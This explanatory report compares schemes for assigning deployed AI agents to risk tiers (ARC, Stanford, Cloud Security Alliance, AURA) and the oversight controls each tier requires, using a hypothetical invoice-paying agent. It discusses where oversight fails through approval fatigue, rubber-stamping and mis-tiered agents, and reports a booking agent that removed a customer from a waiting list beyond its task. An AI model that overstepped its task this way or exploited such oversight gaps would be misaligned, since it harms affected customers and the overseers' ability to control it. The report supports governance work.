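# Matching oversight controls to the risk tier of a deployed AI agent

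## What tier-matched controls are and why they are proposed for AI agents

Tier-matched controls are safeguards that an organisation applies to an AI agent in proportion to the harm the agent could do. The organisation sorts its agents into low-, medium- and high-risk tiers and requires more oversight at each higher tier. For example, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) assigns audit logs and basic human checks to the low tier, behavioural boundaries and a kill switch to the medium tier, and third-party validation and continuous monitoring to the high tier.

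An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, not only by producing text. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use, as distinct from the developer, which made the model. The deployer assigns each agent as a whole to a risk tier (low, medium or high), which determines the controls that agent must have.

### What an agent can do that a chatbot cannot

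*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, distinguishes generative AI from agentic AI. Generative AI, such as a chatbot, produces content "for human use or action", and a person decides what to do with it. Agentic AI connects a model to other software so that it can plan and act without a person stepping in.

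The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), compares an agent with a simple chatbot application, which has a model, instructions and perhaps a memory. An agent can also plan and use tools, which let it write to a database, control a device or carry out a transaction. It usually needs credentials to use these tools, meaning the passwords, keys and permissions that other systems accept. It works in a loop, planning a step, taking it, reading the result and planning again. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use that loop to decide whether a system is an agent.

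Because an agent works in a loop, an error at one step can carry into later ones. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure at an early step and then orders far too much or too little stock because of it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with chatbots. A person can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but the same model error inside a financial account may become an action that is hard to reverse, and the agent may repeat it before anyone notices. A meeting booked for the wrong day is easy to undo, but an email to an outside party or a contract is not.

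A hypothetical agent reads supplier invoices, matches each one to a purchase order and pays it. If it misreads a bank account number, the money goes to the wrong account, and the agent can make the same mistake on the next forty invoices before anyone checks the ledger.

### Six controls and what each one does

| Control | What it is | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A person must agree before an action happens | Prevents |
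| Behavioural boundary | A limit on what the agent may do or reach, whether its instructions state the limit or the surrounding system enforces it | Prevents |
| Audit log | A record of actions, approvals and inputs from which someone can reconstruct events | Detects, afterwards |
| Continuous monitoring | Automated or human watching of a running agent, with alerts that lead to intervention | Detects, during the run |
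| Kill switch | A mechanism that halts the agent's activity, including its access and the work it has already queued | Stops |
| Third-party validation | Testing, audit or certification by a body independent of developer and deployer | Verifies |

Reid and colleagues use a similar division. Their prevention controls act before a failure, recovery controls detect a failure under way and limit the damage, and assurance activities check that the other controls work. They would class the audit log separately, as a foundational control, because much else depends on it. Without a record, investigators cannot trace a bad payment and auditors cannot check whether approvals were meaningful.

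Human-in-the-loop control requires a person to approve an action before it happens. Under human-on-the-loop control, the agent acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene, so it is a form of monitoring rather than prevention. Even when prior approval is required, what it can catch depends on what the person sees. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step. Reviewers also pay less attention as requests accumulate, which is called approval fatigue.

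Behavioural boundaries exist mainly to limit overreach, where an agent acts beyond what its task authorised. ASD (2026) described a small instance in August, in which a booking agent removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it.

The timing of oversight matters most when an action can't be undone. If an agent asks for approval only after it has acted, the review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange notification rather than control. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) makes the more guarded claim that reviewing payments, external emails or changes to live databases only afterward is not enough when their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk.

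Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put this into mathematics. They are economists in the Federal Reserve System, writing in their own names, and they adapt the formula by which banks estimate losses on loans:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × blast radius

Blast radius is the number of people or systems that a failure can affect. A behavioural boundary can make a failure less likely, and a fast kill switch can reduce its blast radius. But for irreversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee prove that if a deployer sets a ceiling on the worst outcomes, only prevention can keep the agent under it, however much detection or rollback is added. The proof rests on an axiom that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. This is a strong assumption that already contains much of the conclusion, and an approval step that holds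 a payment until someone has looked at it would be a counterexample. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative. It still gives a useful warning against counting a log or an alert as protection from harm that will be done before anyone reads it.

### Why not give every agent every control?

Oversight takes money and attention, and those who favour tiers want to concentrate both where the harm would be greatest. A reviewer who gives two minutes to each of 500 approval requests a day needs nearly seventeen hours. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further, saying that approving each action is impossible once agents run long chains of actions. It instead places human decisions at points chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility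 and sensitivity.

Reid and colleagues justify tier-matched controls by ordinary risk management. A deployer may accept a higher failure rate and fewer controls when the possible harm is minor, but should want more and stronger controls when the stakes are high. Syed and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant and a clinical agent, which should not have the same safeguards.

There is also a safety argument for matching controls to risk, and it is probably the better one. IMDA warns that continuously overseeing agents makes people prone to alert fatigue and to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output because a machine produced it. If so, requiring human approval for every request may weaken the check on the few dangerous ones, on top of the extra work it creates for harmless ones.

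One concern about tier-matched controls is that assigning an agent to the wrong tier removes protection without anyone noticing. A high-risk agent labelled low-risk is spared the heavier controls. The mistake causes no immediate failure, and the agent runs without the monitoring that might have exposed it. According to Syed and colleagues, this usually happens when safeguards suited to low-tier uses are carried over to high-tier deployments, often because deployment moves faster than risk assessment.

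A risk tier that is correct when assigned can later become wrong. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the EU's AI Act, which also sorts systems by risk, rests on an unstated assumption that a system has clear bounds at deployment and a fairly stable risk profile afterwards. They find this assumption unreliable for agents that act and adapt on their own. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that scores in their own framework depend on who does the scoring and reflect a single point in time.

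Uniform controls avoid this failure because they don't depend on labelling each agent correctly. One compromise is to require a minimum set of controls for every agent and use tiers only to decide what to add. ASD (2026) leans in that direction in its notice launching the Five Eyes guidance. It tells organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks, but still asks for strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring and human oversight. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, reserve continuous monitoring for the top tier. The disagreement is therefore partly about which controls every agent should have, and both positions have drawbacks.

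### Sorting agents and sorting actions

Tiering can mean two different practices, and much advice conflates them. A deployer can assign a risk tier to the whole agent, or it can use action-level tiering, which sorts the agent's proposed actions into those that run, those that wait for approval and those that are refused.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into risk tiers, each with its own controls. Low-risk reads go ahead under narrow permissions and are logged. Medium-risk operations must pass a check on the server. External messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments need fresh approval from the resource owner. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Five Eyes guidance similarly calls for human approval of actions "where the cost of error is high", such as system resets and the deletion of critical records.

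A case in IMDA's framework shows how easily the two get mixed up. Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent and scored every type of ticket on three points: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review it at each step. Password resets and similar requests, 60% of the tickets, go through without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. For another 30%, such as repairs to failed connections between systems, the agent writes a diagnosis and an engineer must sign off before anything runs. The last 10%, including production deployments and security changes, are off limits to the agent. Dayos calls these Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, but all three apply to a single agent. They are tiers of work. (Reid and colleagues use the word in yet another sense, for how far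 one organisation's governance reaches over the agents that interact.)

The distinction matters because some controls apply to a whole agent and others to individual actions. Certification by an outside auditor, kill switches and monitoring apply to the agent. Human approval works better for individual actions. An agent that reads a thousand documents and sends one payment needs a human to approve the payment but hardly needs one for the reading, and a single label for the whole agent doesn't show which actions need approval.

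Action-level tiering, however, can miss risks that arise from a sequence of actions. Reading a customer file and sending an email may each be routine, but an agent that does one after the other can leak the file. A deployer who assesses only single steps may allow both. The two practices therefore complement each other. The agent's tier determines which controls must be in place before it runs, and action-level rules determine what happens at each step.

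### From automation scales to autonomy levels

The idea that automation comes in degrees is much older than language models. Liu and colleagues trace it to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it into a model of types and levels of human interaction with automation. The best-known descendant is SAE J3016, the standard that grades driving automation. Liu and colleagues cite it to show that such a scale can support both regulation and industry practice in a field where mistakes can be fatal.

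For AI agents, Liu and colleagues adopt the five-level autonomy scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which is based on the role left to the user.

| Level | The user is | Who plans and acts | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user directs everything; the agent helps on request | Control the whole workflow |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent both plan and carry out tasks | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work |
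| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Comment, pause the agent, request changes |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs sign-off | Approve, refuse, supply credentials |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the scale with an agent that is asked for a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. At L1 the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms, while at L5 the agent hands over a finished report. The agent, its tools and the request stay the same, and only the design changes. Their main claim is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

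*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including this one and that of Morris and colleagues, who instead expect higher levels of autonomy to arrive as capabilities grow. Both scales use the terms "consultant" and "collaborator", but Morris and colleagues apply them to the AI (consultant at level 2, collaborator at level 3), while Feng and colleagues apply them to the user (collaborator at L2, consultant at L3). The term "consultant level" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the scale.

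For a deployer, viewing autonomy as a design choice is more useful, because it makes autonomy something the deployer can reduce. But risk depends on both an agent's autonomy and what it is able to do, so an autonomy level alone does not determine a risk tier. Feng and colleagues mention an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can only call a calculator. It has high autonomy but could do very little damage. IMDA also distinguishes autonomy from action-space, which is the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow.

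The levels also describe how the designers meant the agent to work, which may differ from how people use it. Oversight at L4 depends on the approver, and an L4 agent whose approver agrees to every request is effectively operating at L5. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an open problem at L4, along with the difficulty an agent may have in recognising which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

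### What the evidence has to answer

Two figures show how well a check screens actions, whether a person or a program performs it. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. Both are needed, because a check that stops every action has a miss rate of zero but a false-alarm rate of 100%. Human oversight needs further measures. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes measuring detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and how well the system recovers, rather than just checking that an approval button exists.

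Good results for individual controls would not show that matching controls to tiers works better than giving every agent the same controls. A kill switch can pass every test and still do nothing for an agent whose tier did not require one. A fair comparison would hold total spending on oversight constant, spread it evenly over one group of agents and by tier over another, and count the harm in both, including harm from agents in the wrong tier. The published schemes have weaker evidence than this comparison would provide. Syed and colleagues state that their four-tier framework still lacks empirical validation, and Liu and colleagues demonstrate theirs on hypothetical agents.

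## Assigning an agent to a risk tier

ARC, the framework that Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, produces a tier by a fixed procedure, so anyone can work through it by hand and see which answers matter. (Singapore's government technology agency has a different framework with the same acronym, the Agentic Risk & Capability Framework of Khoo, Foo and Lee.)

### How ARC arrives at a tier

The assessor begins with two steps that don't affect the tier. First, they record the agent's name, type, industry and region. Then they use a checklist to establish whether the system has a goal, perceives its surroundings, acts on them, works in a loop, adapts to feedback and has a stopping condition.

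Two inputs do. One is the autonomy level on the scale of Feng and colleagues, where ARC treats L1 and L2 as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium and L5 as high. The other is a set of twelve dimensions, each of which the assessor scores 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high). ARC averages these scores, leaving out any dimension that doesn't apply to the type of agent, and also keeps the highest single score. The tier then follows:

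- Tier 1 (low): every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- Tier 2 (medium): the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. An autonomy level of L3 or L4 also lifts an agent on the border between low and medium.
- Tier 3 (high): any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is L5.

A system made of several agents gets the same tier as its riskiest agent, so a deployer can't lower the tier by splitting one agent into a harmless agent that reads and a dangerous one that makes payments.

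### Scoring the invoice agent

Scoring the invoice agent requires a fuller description. Suppose it works in the accounts department of a mid-sized company. It reads invoices from a shared mailbox and looks up each purchase order. If the supplier, quantities and prices agree, it sends the payment through the company's accounting system. If they don't, it asks a clerk. The clerk can also watch the payment queue and cancel a payment before that evening's bank run. After that, the company has to ask the recipient to return the money. The agent remembers earlier invoices only within a batch. It sees internal prices and suppliers' bank details, and it directs no other agents.

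The agent works alone until something needs a person, so its autonomy level is L4. The table below gives ARC's rubric in shortened form, with scores for two versions of the agent. The first version pays matched invoices itself, while the second only prepares each payment for a clerk to release.

| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Agent pays | Clerk releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | A person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 2 | 1 |
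| Decision scope | The task at hand | A business function | The whole enterprise | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps | Continuous autonomous loops | 2 | 2 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Full authority to execute transactions | 3 | 2 |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 2 | 2 |
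| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The enterprise or the public | 2 | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or cascading effects | 2 | 1 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable | 2 | 2 |
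| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Across sessions or by inference | 1 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external paths | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | | 22 | 19 |
| **Average** | | | | 1.83 | 1.58 |
| **Tier** | | | | 3 | 2 |

The first version is in Tier 3 because of a single score. The agent executes payments, so it scores 3 for action authority, and its other eleven scores are all 2 or lower.

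In the second version, the company has withdrawn the agent's permission to release money, so action authority falls to 2. Reversibility falls to 1 because anyone in the department can delete an unreleased payment. Autonomy also falls to 1, which is slightly generous because that score is for agents that need approval for every action, and nobody approves this agent's reading and matching. A stricter assessor would leave autonomy at 2, for a total of 20, but the tier would be the same. The agent moves from high risk to medium only because of the change in action authority.

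That is useful to a deployer, who can redesign an agent rather than accept its tier. But the reasoning is circular, because the clerk's release is itself a control, and it has lowered the tier that decides which controls the agent must have. If the clerk releases every payment without looking, the company faces nearly the same risk as before with lighter requirements. One precaution is to score the agent both with the clerk (which risk managers call residual risk) and without (inherent risk), and keep both results. The company would then know that it relies on the clerk's attention to keep a high-risk agent in the medium tier.

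### Why the average never decides

Leaving aside L5, ARC's rule sets an agent's tier to its highest score. The rule also includes the average score, but the average never changes the result. If every score is 1, the average is 1, so an agent that meets the first condition for Tier 1 also meets the second. If the average is 1.5 or higher, at least one score must be 2 or 3, and the highest score already determines the tier.

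Liu and colleagues justify the average by saying it distinguishes medium risk from low, but it doesn't do so for any set of scores. The provision for borderline agents at L3 and L4 has a similar problem, because an agent either has a score above 1 or doesn't, and the paper doesn't define a border between the two.

The rule also makes Tier 1 very hard to reach. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each allow 531,441 different score sheets, of which one gives Tier 1, 4,095 give Tier 2, and 527,345 give Tier 3. Real agents are not spread evenly over these possibilities, but few agents worth deploying would qualify as low risk, because they must have no memory even within a session, touch only public or non-sensitive data, stay inside one internal system, and need a person's approval for every action.

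Liu and colleagues score seven illustrative profiles, one for each type of agent they distinguish, and none lands in Tier 1.

| Profile | Autonomy level | Average | Highest score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | L5 | 2.33 | 3 | 3 |
| Tool-using agent | L3 | 2.08 | 3 | 3 |
| Physical agent | L5 | 1.92 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision support | L1–L2 | 1.42 | 3 | 3 |
| Transaction agent | L3 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
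| Knowledge assistant | L1–L2 | 1.17 | 2 | 2 |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete) | L1 | 1.17 | 2 | 2 |

The autocomplete tool is the clearest example of a problem with the scoring. It suggests code that a developer can accept or ignore, and it can't run anything or change files. In a separate list of coding assistants by type of deployment, Liu and colleagues expect such a tool to fall in Tier 1. But their scoring puts it in Tier 2, because it keeps context within a session and may see confidential source code. It is hard to think of a workplace agent that would count as low risk if this tool doesn't.

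The transaction agent has the opposite problem. Liu and colleagues describe these agents as executing purchases, payments and claims, but give their profile a 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. The rubric gives full authority to execute transactions a 3, which would put the profile in Tier 3. They also give it a 1 for reversibility and blast radius. The paper says these agents act autonomously and places them at L3, so the low scores can't be defended by assuming that the agent only proposes purchases.

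A deployer who copied this profile for the invoice agent would therefore put it in Tier 2, although the rubric puts it in Tier 3. ARC has a checkbox for financial transaction processing, but it is one of several additional risk factors that influence the recommended controls without changing the tier. Liu and colleagues present the profiles as illustrations and tell users to score their own system instead of inferring a tier from its type, and the transaction profile is a good reason to follow that advice.

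### Is ARC too strict?

Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that one high score should not be enough for the top tier, and they offer a counterexample to their own position. Britain's National Health Service adopted ambient voice technology despite its high-risk features. Liu and colleagues credit the technology with large gains in clinical efficiency, but a strict rule might have discouraged its adoption.

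The paper argues that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. For example, the decision-support profile averages only 1.42, so a scheme based on the average would rate it low risk, even though some systems of this type handle regulated medical or financial records. The paper adds that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. It also predicts that products built without regard to governance won't survive once binding laws arrive, but offers no evidence for this.

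The argument about averaging seems right to methodical risk officers and most engineers, since sound cables don't make a bridge safe when another cable is cracked. It supports escalating on a single high score, but it doesn't show that every 3 deserves the same response. A surgical robot and a decision-support tool with access to regulated records both land in Tier 3, though the robot needs controls that protect the patient and the tool mainly needs controls that protect its data. The rule also treats autonomy as dangerous by itself, so Feng and colleagues' L5 agent goes straight to the top tier even though its only tool is a calculator.

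If most agents end up in the same high tier, tiers lose much of their purpose. Keeping the twelve scores alongside the tier would help, since they show what raised the agent's tier.

The framework's publisher also has an interest in how many agents are assigned to Tier 3. ARC recommends third-party validation for that tier, and the Responsible AI Institute, where all three authors work, offers independent validation and issues trust badges under the same TrustX name. A rule that sends many agents to Tier 3 creates demand for these services, though that doesn't make the rule wrong.

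### Descriptions, products and averages

*Know Your Risks*, Stanford's guide to classifying AI agents, defines three classes with written descriptions rather than scores. A Low system might only search and summarise low-risk data for internal use. A Moderate system informs internal decisions or uses tools in a limited way within a defined workflow. A system is High if it meets any one of three conditions: it makes tool calls that affect administrative, high-risk or health data, it operates across systems of record without human oversight, or it takes actions that are not easily reversible.

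An invoice agent in Stanford's accounts office would be High if it paid suppliers itself, since it would change administrative data and a payment that has left the bank is not easy to reverse. Letting a clerk release each payment makes the answer less clear. The agent still makes tool calls on administrative data, which points to High, but it does so in a limited way inside a defined workflow, which is Stanford's description of Moderate. The classes overlap, and the guide gives no rule for choosing between them. (Stanford asks for human approval of spending at every tier, so the clerk would probably be there anyway.)

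Written descriptions have an advantage over ARC because Stanford's Low class includes actual systems, such as spam filters, AI-powered search and a research chatbot. They are also quicker to apply, but two people who disagree have no scores to compare.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association that publishes security guidance, uses multiplication. Its scheme begins with the worst thing that could happen if the system made a mistake or someone misused it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) then sets out this formula:

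system risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the business depends on the system, and functions such as payments raise its score. Permission is what the system can read, change or execute. Impact is the most harm a single adverse event could plausibly do. Each factor is scored from 1 to 3, and the result ranges from 1 to 81.

The invoice agent might score 3 for criticality, 2 for autonomy, 3 for permission (it writes to a live payment system) and 2 for impact, for a product of 36. If a clerk releases the payments, autonomy falls to 1 and permission to 2, and the product drops by two thirds, to 12. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a shorter introduction to the scheme, presents this sensitivity to small changes as a benefit because it shows a deployer where modest restrictions would reduce risk most.

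Multiplying the scores reflects the fact that an agent with no permissions can do no damage however autonomous it is, which a sum or a maximum doesn't. But the scores are only ranks, so a 2 for autonomy isn't necessarily twice as risky as a 1, and the agent with the clerk isn't necessarily a third as risky as the one without. Multiplication can also hide a single severe problem, which ARC's rule is meant to prevent. An agent with one 3 and three 1s gets a product of 3, lower than the 4 for an agent with two 2s and two 1s.

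The published scheme contains errors. The text describes a five-point scale, but the printed scale has three points. The example of a high-risk agent, which can change access policies in a live system, has scores of 3, 2, 3 and 3. These multiply to 54, but the paper prints 48, which no four scores between 1 and 3 can produce. More seriously, the paper doesn't specify which totals count as low, medium or high, so the invoice agent's total of 36 has no assigned tier.

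The tier has to be assigned from the written descriptions. The Cloud Security Alliance classes an agent that negotiates with suppliers and orders stock by itself as medium risk, because managers can correct its mistakes and the losses are bearable. It classes a bank's trading algorithm as high risk, because the algorithm could lose millions in seconds. The invoice agent looks more like the stock-ordering agent, at least if the company caps what it can pay. It is therefore probably medium risk under the Alliance's tiers, which depend on the size of the loss, but high risk under ARC, where executing transactions is enough.

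Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score single actions instead of whole agents, so their framework is a form of action-level tiering. A language model or a person rates an action from 0 to 1 on each relevant dimension, such as privacy or reversibility. If a dimension matters in several contexts, AURA first averages over those. The overall score is a weighted average, scaled to 100:

γ = 100 × (sum of weight × risk) ÷ (sum of weights)

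Under the paper's sample thresholds, an action scoring below 30 goes ahead, one between 30 and 60 gets some safeguard, and one above 60 goes to a human. In its worked example, a web agent's attempt to submit a sign-up form containing personal data scores 58, so the agent stops to confirm the email address and verify the user. Consent alone scored 0.80, or 80 on the threshold scale, which would have sent the action to a human if it hadn't been averaged with lower scores.

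Changing the weights can also move a payment into a different band. Suppose an assessor rates the invoice agent's payment on the five dimensions from the sign-up example: 0.2 for consent, 0.6 for autonomy, 0.9 for reversibility, 0.8 for cascading impact and 0.3 for privacy. With equal weights the score is 56, in the middle band. Doubling the weight on reversibility raises the score to 62, and the same payment now needs a human.

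Satta Chiris and Mishra partly deal with this by also calculating how unevenly the risk is spread. A low average with a high variance means that one or two dimensions dominate, and they recommend reviewing those separately. On the invented scores above, the variance is about 0.07, the same as in the sign-up example. But the sample thresholds use only the average, so a deployer has to add a rule for variance. Choosing the weights is also a problem, because they suggest giving half the total weight to universal concerns, including transparency and fairness, which may have little to do with whether a payment can be reversed.

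Averages can be even more lenient. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) averages four scores from 1 to 3, for autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and how readily the system's own policy changes, and proposes 2.5 as a provisional threshold for one layer of mandatory controls. The invoice agent would score 2, 2, 2 and 1, which averages 1.75 with equal weights. If it made irreversible payments with no supervision, its autonomy and reversibility scores would rise to 3, but its average would be only 2.25. It would stay below the threshold unless its score for blast radius or policy change also rose.

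| Scheme | Agent pays by itself | Clerk releases each payment |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (Liu and colleagues) | High | Medium |
| Stanford | High | Moderate or High |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 36 of 81, probably medium | 12 of 81, probably medium |
| AURA (Satta Chiris and Mishra) | Payment scores 56 or 62, depending on weights | Preparing a payment scores about 22, low |

The scores behind the last two rows are invented, and another assessor could defend different ones. Even so, the choice of scheme can affect an agent's tier as much as the facts about the agent do. A company that calls its invoice agent "medium risk" therefore tells readers little unless it also names the scheme and the version of the agent it assessed.

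### Would two assessors choose the same tier?

None of these four schemes has a published test of whether different people assign the same agent to the same tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge subjectivity in ARC's scoring and rely on detailed rubrics to reduce it. Studies of related tasks give some idea of how much such rubrics might help.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports the most encouraging result, though for rating individual threats rather than whole agents. Eight people from universities and industry applied a common scoring rubric to 25 threats against a protocol for payments by agents. For any two participants, their scores put a threat in the same severity band 92% of the time, and 111 of 120 ratings matched the original rater's band. The participants first practised on two examples. They rated only the rubric's components, and the researchers derived the band from those ratings.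 The 92% is not adjusted for chance agreement, which can be high if most threats belong in the same band.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. That much disagreement would be a serious problem for ARC, because a difference of one level on one dimension can change the tier. The disagreements clustered where documents described a control but nothing showed that software enforced it. An assessor of the invoice agent would face this difficulty if a company manual said that clerks release all payments but the agent still held the credentials to release them itself.

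People agree less when they have less information. Researchers often measure agreement with statistics on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged the likelihood and severity of possible AI harms, and their agreement averaged 0.14 on likelihood and 0.09 on severity. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), AI experts reached 0.51 when rating how much human involvement various work tasks would need, which suggests that even specialists may differ on an autonomy level. People also disagree about single actions. Three annotators for *DelegationBench* (2026) reached 0.44 when deciding whether an agent should act, ask, request or refuse.

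Better wording probably explains some of the gap between these results, but we can't tell how much because the studies differ in their raters, scales and subject matter. Concrete anchors at least take little effort to provide. *Recursive Governance* (2026) ties its ten-point impact score to examples: 5 for recommendations that a human decision-maker uses, and 10 for direct write access to a trading system without human confirmation. It also requires the head of the business line to assign the score and the chief risk officer, or a delegate, to countersign it, which guards against a team quietly scoring its own project too low.

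Legal classes are not much easier to apply. For *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) watched 11 employees of a large industrial company use a web tool to classify their own AI systems under the EU's AI Act, then had 67 more use it unobserved. In the first group, half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool alone. In the second, 21 of 67 had difficulty with particular questions. Some participants in the first group classified a system wrongly because they considered how someone might misuse it, when the question was about its intended purpose. People also struggled with systems that had many functions or were still in development, and both are often true of general-purpose agents. The study did not measure whether two people would classify the same system alike.

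The invoice agent's tier can depend on how an assessor reads the word "full" in ARC's description of a 3 for action authority. One assessor reads it as the power to complete a payment, scores 3, and puts the agent in Tier 3. Another notes that the agent can pay only invoices that match an order, judges this authority to be limited, scores 2, and puts the same agent in Tier 2. A third might count the bank as a third-party system and score system reach 3, in which case even the clerk's release would not bring the agent down to Tier 2.

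A deployer can find such disputes by having two people score each agent separately and write down a reason for every score. If they still disagree after talking it over, the deployer can follow the assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, who gave a control the weaker of the two scores when the evidence was ambiguous. The equivalent in ARC is to take the higher risk score, which puts a disputed payment agent in Tier 3.

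## Choosing the controls for each tier

ARC and Stanford each publish a list of controls for every risk tier. Two government documents recommend many of the same controls but don't sort whole agents into tiers.

One of these is IMDA's framework. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version at Davos in January (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The other is the Five Eyes guidance, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released on 1 May with ASD, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

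### What each framework asks for

| Framework | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (Liu and colleagues) | Documentation, basic human checks, audit logs | Behavioural boundaries, kill switch, enhanced monitoring | Third-party validation, continuous monitoring, regulatory reporting, possibly board approval |
| Stanford | Self-deployment checklist, users who know the best practices, reassessment when the scope changes | Regular monitoring, accuracy testing, stated limitations, a feedback channel, a path for escalation to a person | Human oversight, data risk assessment, annual review, tested kill switch |
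| Singapore (IMDA), no fixed tiers | For every agent: minimum access, its own identity, a way to take it offline, testing, monitoring | No separate list | Human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| Five Eyes guidance (ASD and partners), by action | For every agent: minimum privileges, logs, live monitoring, a means of interruption | Approval by more than one agent | Approval by more than one agent and by a person |

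Stanford applies its list to its own systems, while the other three documents contain recommendations. Liu and colleagues describe the entries in ARC's rows as examples, so a deployer can't treat the rows as complete. Liu and colleagues also don't explain how the "enhanced" monitoring of Tier 2 differs from the "continuous" monitoring of Tier 3.

Stanford also sorts each agent by where it acts and who receives its output. An individual agent works under one person's credentials, and its main risk is leaked data. An internal workflow agent works under a department's credentials, often with elevated privileges, so Stanford asks for narrow permissions, an isolated environment, human review, full audit logs and periodic re-review. An external-facing agent must disclose that it is an AI and have content filters and a named person on call. It must also have continuous monitoring, which Stanford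 bases on contact with outsiders rather than on the risk tier.

One of IMDA's case studies supports this second sort. Stability Solutions, a data infrastructure company, runs 26 internal agents and gives them as much information as possible. When it built an agent to answer questions from outsiders, it restricted that agent to a specially prepared dataset and had employees vet incoming messages before they reached the agent. A deployer who looked only at what each agent could do might have missed the difference, since the outward-facing agent mostly answers questions.

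The pharmaceutical company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, also sets requirements by grade, placing its agents on five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest levels go through a light approval process, those at the middle levels need an AI impact assessment, and those at higher levels go to enterprise architects for review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD is building software that enforces its policies while an agent runs, and it won't enable the highest levels until that software is in place. IMDA presents both cases as examples of practice and reports no measurement of whether the controls reduced harm.

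### The kill switch

ARC first lists a kill switch at Tier 2. Stanford's tier table lists one only at High, where the deployer must test it and keep it on file. In its general guardrails, however, Stanford tells deployers to implement kill switches without naming a tier. Perhaps Stanford wants every agent to have one and only deployers of high-risk agents to prove that it works, but the guide doesn't state this explicitly. IMDA includes procedures for taking agents offline among the limits that every deployer should consider.

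There is a reasonable case for not building shutdown switches for low-risk agents. An agent in ARC's Tier 1 takes no action that a person hasn't approved, so the person can stop it by withholding approval, and there is little or no queued work to cancel. A company with 200 such agents could spend weeks building and testing switches for them before it builds one for the single agent that can pay suppliers.

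The case for including them is that companies get tiers wrong and lose track of agents. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. It recommends that one system issue every agent's identity and permissions, so that the company can spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs. A company that keeps such a register can already stop any agent simply by withdrawing its access.

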